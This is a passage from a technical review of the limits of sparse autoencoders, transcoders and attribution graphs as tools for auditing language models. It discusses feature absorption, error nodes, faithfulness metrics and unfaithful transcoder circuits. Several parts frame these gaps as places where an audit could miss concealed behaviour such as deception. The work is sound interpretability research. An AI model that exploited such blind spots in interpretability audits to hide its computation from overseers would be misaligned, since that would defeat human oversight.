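Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case of this kind, and reproduced absorption in a four-entry SAE trained on four artificial features. The SAE learned all four features correctly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, the entry for the more general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was active.

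They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE at layer 3, an entry responded to most tokens that start with S but not to "short", which activated an entry for that word instead. The "short" entry's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main entry's did, but the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to identify the first letter. Once they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

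Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, and they concluded that changing the size or sparsity alone would not fix it. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main entries are completely off and a single other entry activates in their place. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several entries absorb the feature. For example, it describes a "starts with S" feature that activates on 95% of the tokens that start with S but misses an arbitrary 5%.

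An entry labelled "deception" could have the same kind of hole, staying off for a particular form of deception that has its own entry. To look for holes, researchers need examples that contain the concept, and these are hard to find for rare concepts. Anthropic's team had Claude search 160,000 snippets of text, about 20 million tokens, for each of four concepts. They did not find enough mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test its feature.

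### What helps, and whether the limit has moved

Larger dictionaries learn rarer concepts, but they use many of their extra entries to divide up concepts that smaller ones already had. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes, and the smallest one's "San Francisco" feature split into two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features that the smallest one lacked. Splitting can make a dictionary less useful if the general concept disappears. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a "punctuation marks" feature splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

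More entries can even make a dictionary less reliable. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries for Qwen3-1.7B, with the same number of active features. On attention outputs, the larger dictionary preserved the model's predictions less consistently. They suggested splitting and absorption as possible causes but did not test this.

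Training on specialized text can reduce the number of dictionary entries needed to learn a rare concept. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of general text but once in 10,000 tokens of a specialized collection, the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that about 10,000 entries would be enough, provided frequency in the dictionary's own training text is what matters. The medical SAEs described earlier are consistent with this, since they explained more variance than general ones, but whether the improvement came from rare concepts was not measured.

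Someone who already knows which concept to target could instead train a linear probe, which outperformed the SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts and may be less effective for acting on known ones. This is a good reason to use SAEs in audits, but concepts that are both unknown and rare are among the least likely to have a dictionary entry.

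The most direct attempt to help dictionaries learn rare features without choosing them in advance is BeFOND, a method from Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. It addresses the speed of learning. Ordinary gradient descent improves an entry only on examples where its feature is active. For an isolated feature that is active with probability ρ, the error in the entry's direction shrinks over training time t as

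$$e^{-\eta\rho t},$$

where η is the learning rate. In their version of the SynthSAEBench data, the most common feature is active with a probability of 0.4 and the rarest with 0.0005, so the rarest takes 800 times as long to learn. Adam, the optimizer that many SAEs use, reduces this gap without closing it. BeFOND adjusts each update for the feature's frequency, so that the error shrinks as e<sup>−ηt</sup> for rare and common features alike. The proof assumes that the estimated feature activity stays fixed during the update and that the method's estimates of how often features occur are accurate.

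BeFOND also replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation in which overlapping features suppress one another. When the dictionary had one entry for each of the 16,384 true features, BeFOND recovered feature directions better than every other method tested and was best at detecting the rarest quarter of features. Its F1 score on that quarter was 0.28 after 1,000 updates, while two versions with ordinary gradients scored lower even after 100,000. Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so the frequency adjustment may not account for the whole difference.

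The results on a real model are harder to interpret. Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 524,000 entries on Gemma 2 2B and tested how well a single feature could detect concepts in 113 classification tasks. As the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 entries, BeFOND's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.9%, while two ordinary types of SAE improved by about 0.6 percentage points. At the largest size, BeFOND also beat the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on 160 times as much data.

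Such a gain in efficiency would be very important, because Olah considered it a critical open question whether dictionary learning could become orders of magnitude more efficient. But an ordinary Matryoshka SAE trained on the same small amount of data scored 77.4%, about the same as Gemma Scope. Extra data therefore seems to improve scores on this test very little, and most of the apparent saving is not specific to BeFOND. On a similar test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the partly random dictionaries described earlier reached 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for fully trained ones. Neither result shows whether BeFOND found rare features in Gemma.

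The rarest features in the artificial data are also far more common than the ones Olah had in mind. They are active in about one activation in 2,000, while the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet included about half of the concepts that occur once in 12 million tokens. BeFOND learns more from each example of a rare feature, but a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably not appear at all in the 50 million tokens used to train BeFOND. It would appear about eight times in the 8 billion tokens used for the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as a BatchTopK SAE. The work of 2025 and 2026 has improved the learning of moderately rare features in artificial data, but it has not yet shown that dictionaries can find the much rarer ones Olah described.

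## Unexplained computation in circuits

A circuit has to explain how a model gets from a prompt to an output. If it leaves out part of the computation at one step, it may also fail to show where the inputs to later steps came from. The unexplained share of a circuit can therefore be much larger than the reconstruction error at any single layer.

### Circuits of attention heads

Early circuits in language models used attention heads as nodes, not dictionary features. Attention heads are the units within an attention layer, and each copies information between token positions in its own way. The most studied example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object.

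They measured performance as the difference between the logits of the two names (a logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities). The average difference was 3.56 in favour of the right name, so the model typically gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to steer the heads at the end of the sentence away from "John", so that those heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

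To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. F(C) is the average logit difference that the circuit C then produces, and F(M) is that of the whole model M. They set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the two still match after the same damage. For every set K of nodes in the circuit, |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small, where ∖K means that the nodes in K are ablated too.
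- Minimality: every node matters. For each node v there is some set K for which ablating v as well as K makes a large difference to the circuit's performance.

The completeness criterion is meant to detect redundant mechanisms that a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to perform the task. A circuit that contains only one of them is faithful, but ablating that mechanism in both the circuit and the model stops the circuit from working while the model still performs the task.

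The gap in faithfulness was 0.46, so the circuit left 13% of the logit difference unexplained. The circuit seemed complete when Wang and colleagues ablated random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging set one node at a time, they found a difference of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the model's original performance. They could not check all of the 26 heads' subsets, which number about 67 million, so worse cases may exist. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1%.

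GPT-2 small has redundant heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated the main name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A simpler circuit, without these backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer, matched the model's output more closely than the full circuit did, with a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but simple tests showed that it was less complete.

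The 13% also excludes the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running in every test and did not try to explain. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Some of the 87% credited to the circuit therefore depends on unexplained computation in the MLPs.

### How far the score depends on the ablation

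*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable kinds of ablation, some of which gave faithfulness scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and a score below 0% means it favours the wrong name.

Ablating the connections between heads, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially. Replacing ablated activations with those from another sentence, instead of with averages, lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Ablating connections at the positions the circuit specifies, which most closely matches the original hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%.

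The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives the lower score on their data too. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

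Miller and colleagues use a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to explain the role of ablation. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. The connection therefore looks unnecessary under resample ablation but essential under zero ablation. Both results are correct because the choice of ablation determines whether working out a token's position counts as part of the task.

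The choice of ablation method matters for an audit because mean and resample ablation preserve whatever stays constant across the comparison prompts. A mechanism that is equally active on all of those prompts could affect the output and still be missing from a circuit with a perfect score.

Circuits can also fail on slightly different sentences. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automatically discovered circuit that keeps 5% of GPT-2's connections scored 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it, −0.41 on a variant with filler and −0.62 on a three-person variant. Because the circuit did poorly even on the original sentences, these scores provide little evidence about the manual circuit. They do show that a score for one template should not be treated as a score for the whole task.

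### Error nodes in feature circuits

Attention heads often do several unrelated jobs, so later work used dictionary features as nodes, which brings the dictionary's reconstruction error into the circuit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They treated each error vector as a separate node. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

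They studied subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose, for example, between "is" and "are". Let m(C) be the model's performance when every node outside the circuit C is mean-ablated, m(M) that of the full model and m(∅) that of a model with every node ablated. Their faithfulness score is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Small feature circuits did well by this measure only when the error nodes were included. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform, however many features it contained. Removing the error nodes for MLP and attention outputs did less damage, which fits the earlier finding that errors in the residual stream raise a model's loss the most.

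The error nodes alone were not enough for the task either, since ablating a few important features eliminated the model's performance even when all the error nodes stayed in place. A circuit diagram may therefore identify features that are necessary for a behaviour but leave much of what those features depend on unexplained.

The circuits that people interpret explain less of a model's performance than the best-scoring circuits do. Marks and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", and kept only the most influential nodes so that they could label each one by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes, some of them error nodes. It showed a sensible algorithm that detects whether the subject is singular or plural and carries that information past the clause to the verb, but its faithfulness was 0.21, meaning it accounted for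 only about a fifth of the model's performance.

### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which trace the computation behind one output token on one prompt. The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, whose output and error at layer l are

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{dec}^{\,l' \to l}\, a^{l'}, \qquad e^{l} = y^{l} - \hat{y}^{\,l}.$$

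Here a<sup>l′</sup> holds the feature values at layer l′, y<sup>l</sup> is the true output of the MLP at layer l, and e<sup>l</sup> is the error.

Ameisen and colleagues then build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's output ŷ<sup>l</sup> for every MLP output and running the attention layers as usual. They add no error back, so errors in earlier layers alter the inputs to later ones and can build up. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token about 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reported 59% for GPT-2 small.

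A replacement model that often gives a different answer from the original model is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues construct a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators and the error e<sup>l</sup> at every layer and token. They hold these fixed and add the errors back, so that each MLP output is ŷ<sup>l</sup> + e<sup>l</sup> = y<sup>l</sup>. All of the local replacement model's activations and output logits then match the original model's exactly.

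Adding the error to the transcoder's output guarantees this exact match, so the match does not measure the quality of the explanation. A transcoder with no active features would match just as well. Its output would be zero, the error would equal the entire MLP output, and the graph would explain none of what the MLP layers do.

The attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model, with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens. With the nonlinear parts held fixed, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A feature's contribution is its value multiplied by the combined strength of its direct routes to the later node, including those through attention heads.

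Error nodes send contributions to later nodes but receive none. The original model computes the missing part of an MLP output from earlier activations, but the graph includes it as a recorded constant. A path traced back from the output therefore stops when it reaches an error node.

Error nodes can also make features look less important than they are. Suppose a "Texas" feature affects the output by two routes, and the transcoder has no feature for an intermediate step on the second. The graph shows the first route in full, but the second appears to start at an error node, so the "Texas" feature's measured influence leaves it out.

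### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. Both start by taking the absolute value of every contribution and rescaling the contributions to each node so that they add up to 1. If Â is the resulting matrix, the total influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is an entry of

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

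Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the scores for a graph with a single output token t:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \sum_{u \in E} B_{t,u}.$$

In the completeness score, v ranges over the feature nodes and the output node, and f<sub>v</sub> is the share of v's input that comes from non-error nodes. The score weights each node by its influence on the output, and the output node has a weight of 1. In the replacement score, E is the set of prompt tokens. Every path back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node, so this score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt.

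The completeness and replacement scores can differ substantially. For example, in a three-step chain, a prompt token feeds feature A, which feeds feature B, which feeds the output. Feature A, feature B and the output each get 80% of their input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.80, because f<sub>v</sub> is 0.80 at all three nodes. The share of the output that traces back to the prompt is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, so the replacement score is 0.51. With ten such steps, completeness would still be 0.80, but the replacement score would be 0.11.

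Completeness can be high even when no explained path reaches the prompt. Suppose that in a chain of ten nodes, the first gets all its input from an error node and each of the others gets all its input from the node before it. Completeness is then 0.90 and the replacement score is zero. An auditor with this graph would see how the model carried out a decision but not what in the prompt led to it.

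The effect of chain length shows up in real graphs. For a prompt about contacting a patent examiner by telephone, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a set of per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. At 80% per step, 2.3 steps would give a replacement score of 0.60, and at 78%, 3.7 steps would give 0.40. Shorter paths could therefore account for most of the gap in replacement scores, but they are an advantage only if the original model takes similarly short paths.

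Because the scores use absolute values, they can also understate how much an error node matters. If a feature receives contributions of +10 and −9 from explained nodes and +1 from an error node, the explained nodes account for 19 of the 20 units of absolute contribution, or 95%. But the net input is only 2, and the error node supplies half of it.

### What the published graphs explain

The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, used 88 active features per token, and had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features and used 235 active features per token, but its error was higher, at 21.7%.

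Complete graphs are too large to read, with up to millions of connections even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune them, keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. Their default settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. They report the cost for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, counting the removed nodes as errors:

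| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 55 nodes is small enough for a person to study, but 30% of the weighted input to those nodes is unexplained. The published diagrams usually simplify the graph further by grouping similar features and leaving out "boring" but necessary ones, such as features that recognize a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams, so nobody knows how much of the behaviour they account for.

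Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published examples as successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one example, features for a planned rhyme were active before the model began writing the line. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model had not planned a rhyme or the transcoder had no features for the planned word, and the graphs could not show which.

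These examples are good evidence that the mechanisms they describe exist, especially since Lindsey and colleagues checked them by intervening on the original model. Failing to find a mechanism is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because the method also usually finds none when it does not work on a prompt.

The scores from November 2026 are not clearly better. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, ranks the features from all layers together and keeps the 360 highest-scoring ones for each token, whereas an ordinary TopK transcoder keeps 10 in each layer. The middle layers are much harder to reconstruct than the rest, and the ordinary method leaves more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK uses more features there, with about 14 per token on average in layer 16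 and fewer than one in the last layer.

They compared four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on the same 100 prompts:

| Transcoder | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

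Even in the best case, 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. Completeness is higher, at 0.90, but a chain that kept 90% at each step would fall to about 0.62 after four or five steps. Reconstruction error does not reliably predict these scores. The JumpReLU transcoder had the worst FVU but the second-best scores, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. More active features give the graph more explained paths but make it harder to read.

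Zhuo and colleagues found that the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell slowly, as the −0.16 power of dictionary size. They measured this trend over only a fourfold range of sizes. If it held far beyond that range, halving FVU would take roughly 76 times as many features.

The results also depend on the choice of prompts. A prompt was kept only if the model's top guess was correct, the answer was a rare token, and the answer did not appear earlier in the prompt. This filter avoids trivial predictions, but it also excludes the model's mistakes and every case where the model copies an earlier token.

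### What the scores do not count

Both scores count any influence that passes through features as explained, whether or not anyone understands the features, so correcting a feature's label changes neither score. Ameisen and colleagues regard the gap between human labels and what features actually represent as another major source of error. When they tested features for two-digit addition on all 10,000 possible sums, they found many mistakes in the labels they had first assigned from examples of text. One feature they had labeled as meaning that a sum ends in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

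The graph shows only active features, which on a typical token are about 235 of the 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a model's answer can also depend on a feature staying off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and known answers suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are off, but the graph has no nodes for them.

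Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and including every feature that was active on either. This works if a researcher already knows which comparison to make. An auditor who wanted to know why a model had not refused a request or mentioned a concern would need to guess which features could have been active.

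The most serious omission is how attention patterns form, which the graph can't show because it holds them fixed. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows direct connections from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which explains only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word was in the prompt. It leaves out the interesting step, induction, in which the model finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier.

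The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, the model outputs "B". The graph traces this to the "B" in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. Yet such a graph could score 1 for both completeness and replacement, because neither score counts fixed attention patterns as unexplained.

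### Tracing attention

Since July 2025, several groups have tried to fill this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how strongly a head at one token (the query) attends to another (the key). Before the softmax step that turns scores into attention weights, this score is x<sub>q</sub><sup>T</sup>Wx<sub>k</sub>, where x<sub>q</sub> and x<sub>k</sub> are the activations at the two tokens and W is a matrix specific to the head. Replacing each activation with its SAE reconstruction plus error gives

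$$\hat{x}_q^{T} W \hat{x}_k \;+\; \hat{x}_q^{T} W e_k \;+\; e_q^{T} W \hat{x}_k \;+\; e_q^{T} W e_k.$$

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, each computed from the activation at its token. Splitting both activations into dictionary features and reconstruction error gives four terms. Only the term without error splits into interactions between pairs of features. If the features supplied 90% of what the head reads at each token, and all the terms had the same sign, that term would be 81% of the score. Explaining attention is therefore more sensitive to reconstruction error than explaining a single activation.

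For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method found two steps. Some heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by attending from the name to the title before it. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from those heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted typical names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. This suggests that other heads otherwise compensate, much as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

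The method also has drawbacks. To track which heads carry each connection, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. As a result, the connections through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt studied. They tried two alternatives that replace or decompose the attention outputs, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. The method explains each attention score separately, but a head's final attention depends on how the scores for different tokens compare, so a researcher still has to look by hand for what kept the head from attending elsewhere.

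A later article, published in 2026 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, applies the same decomposition to a head that attends from "gleam" back to the end of a line finishing with "dream". It finds features for a shared sound, whereas an ordinary induction head would match identical words. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, looks for the small sets of directions in which queries and keys must align to produce a high attention score. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has added interpretable attention nodes to circuit graphs, and the public tool now supports them for Qwen3-1.7B. These methods reveal part of the missing computation but leave reconstruction errors of their own.

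Error nodes can limit even a successful analysis of attention. For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend to option B because "correct answer" features are active there, and confirmed this by changing those features on different options. They then tried to trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The graph suggested that features for the year combine with end-of-war features from the question, but they couldn't trace the answer further because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

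## Why a small residual can still leave computation unexplained

Removing every error node from a circuit would not guarantee a good explanation. The circuit's parts might be unreadable, or their labels too vague. Its steps might differ from the model's. Another dictionary with the same error might also lead to a different explanation of the same computation.

### Buying lower error with unreadable parts

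Making the explanation as complicated as the model can reduce the error to zero. In the earlier three-dimensional example, a dictionary that can use three features at once reproduces (3, 4, 1) exactly by using one feature for each coordinate, but the explanation is then just the original list of numbers.

An MLP layer's own neurons have the same property. A graph that includes all of them needs no error nodes, so its replacement score is 1, but neurons are the units that dictionaries were meant to improve on. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how much transcoders improve on neurons. They treated each neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative values, and kept only the most active features on each token.

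Used this way, the neurons of Gemma 3 4B replaced the MLP output with an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to correct the output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original (in KL divergence) than transcoders did, although the FVU was still much higher. They found the same pattern in other models. Adding dense components, such as a linear map straight from the layer's input to its output, reduced the FVU but not the KL divergence.

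They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence and transcoders usually aren't. But it still shows that a lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean a better account of what the model does.

The neurons were harder to interpret in some respects. At their highest activations, they scored about as well as transcoder features on an automated test of whether a unit has one meaning, but they did worse over their full range of activations. They also rarely corresponded to specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then looked at the text that activated each one most. This text contained the phrase for 76% of the transcoder features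 but almost none of the neurons.

A single dominant direction can also make the error look small. About 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B lies along one direction, which SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs at this layer explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. An auditor who saw only the first figure would underestimate the error in those directions by a factor of about 890.

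### Labels that fit their features loosely

A dictionary can have a low reconstruction error even if every label is wrong. When EleutherAI replaced an SAE's encoder with a language model's predictions from the labels, Gemma 2 9B's performance collapsed almost completely. EleutherAI also tested separately whether labels predict which features are active and how strongly they activate.

Given a feature's label and a 32-token passage, the language model Llama 3.1 8B predicted whether the feature was active on the last token. It identified 34% of the active features using labels written from each feature's strongest activations, and 42% using labels written from examples across the feature's whole activation range. It missed weakly active features most often, so the labels describe a feature's strongest activations better than its ordinary behaviour.

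Missing weak features does limited harm. When EleutherAI kept only the strongest 20% of the active features, with their true values, the KL divergence had the same order of magnitude as with the full SAE. But when the predictions missed some of the strongest features, the divergence could exceed 10 nats.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Because so few features are active at once, the predictions would need to be correct for 99.9% to 99.99% of the inactive ones. Even when EleutherAI counted only predictions made with more than 99.9% confidence, about 170 features would count as active, although only about 50 were. Those 170 included a truly active feature only about 1% of the time.

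The labels carried even less information about how strongly features were active. When the language model was told which features were active and rated their strength, its ratings correlated with the true values at only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

These results depend on the language model as well as the labels. The experiment used Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, and a current model might write more precise labels and apply them better. But switching to a version of Llama 3.1 with almost nine times as many parameters raised the share of active features identified by only two percentage points.

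Labels can also be too broad. The researchers who developed attribution graphs wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The transcoder had many features that a person would label "say 'during'", but each was active in only some of the contexts, and features in larger transcoders tended to cover fewer. An auditor who reads such a label could wrongly expect the feature to be active whenever the model is about to write the word.

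### The right output by a different route

A transcoder learns to match a layer's output, so it can succeed while computing that output differently from the layer. Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the transcoder's steps match the model's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how training can reward a mismatch between these steps.

In his example, the layer computes the absolute value of each input separately. Two neurons per input can do this exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and transcoders trained on varied data found this solution. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

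$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. This feature recognizes p and reproduces it whole, although the original layer does nothing special with p. The sparsity penalty favours it because it replaces three active features with one.

For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature returns exactly p when the input is p, so the error is zero. But if the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the original layer changes only its first output, while the feature raises each of the first three outputs by 0.1. The explanation is therefore wrong about which inputs affect which outputs, even at p, where its reconstruction is perfect.

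The Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, can detect this. For the first three coordinates, the original layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorizing feature's Jacobian has ones everywhere. Their cosine similarity is 0.58. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

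$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|(J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}})\,v\|^2,$$

where v is a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The right-hand side is much cheaper to estimate than the full matrices. The penalty removed the memorizing feature, though it left some related features slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and doesn't think real transcoders should match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition adds small effects to it that are not worth modelling.

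Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B and its transcoder. Almost all of the similarity came from "neuron features", which are transcoder features that closely copy a single neuron. These reached about 0.3 by themselves. The remaining features, which make a transcoder more than a list of neurons, reached about 0.05, so they capture little of how the layer responds to small changes. The test does not cover larger changes, and superposition would lower the score even for a good transcoder.

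A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a network's layer outputs exactly and still leave out a whole step of the computation. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a two-layer network, with weights set by hand, that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes both XORs, and the second combines them with AND. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Four first-layer features each activated on only one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can write only to their own layer's output, also had no error but kept the second step.

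The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors, so the penalty for writing equally strongly to N layers is only √N times the penalty for writing to one. Using a separate feature in each layer would make it N times as large.

With only 16 inputs, a lookup table is easy to learn, and shortcuts like this may be impractical in a language model. The evidence from real models is suggestive:

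- In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders used similar numbers throughout.
- When Gemma 2 2B recited the MIT software licence, per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which helped to produce the word "sell". Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder's graph had no counterpart to them and suggested pure memorization.

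The post acknowledges that the cross-layer account of the licence could be correct. The intervention makes that less likely, because the model evidently responds to directions that the cross-layer graph left out. One commenter objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the toy example did not test. That standard is reasonable for an audit but hard to meet, because the auditor does not know which new inputs will matter.

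*Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models* measured faithfulness on an 18-layer model by changing a feature in both the original model and the local replacement model and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, the error expected for two vectors of equal length with that similarity. The agreement worsened with each further layer, and larger transcoders were, if anything, slightly less faithful than smaller ones. Predictions from the replacement model are therefore fairly reliable for the next layer but much less reliable at the end of a long chain.

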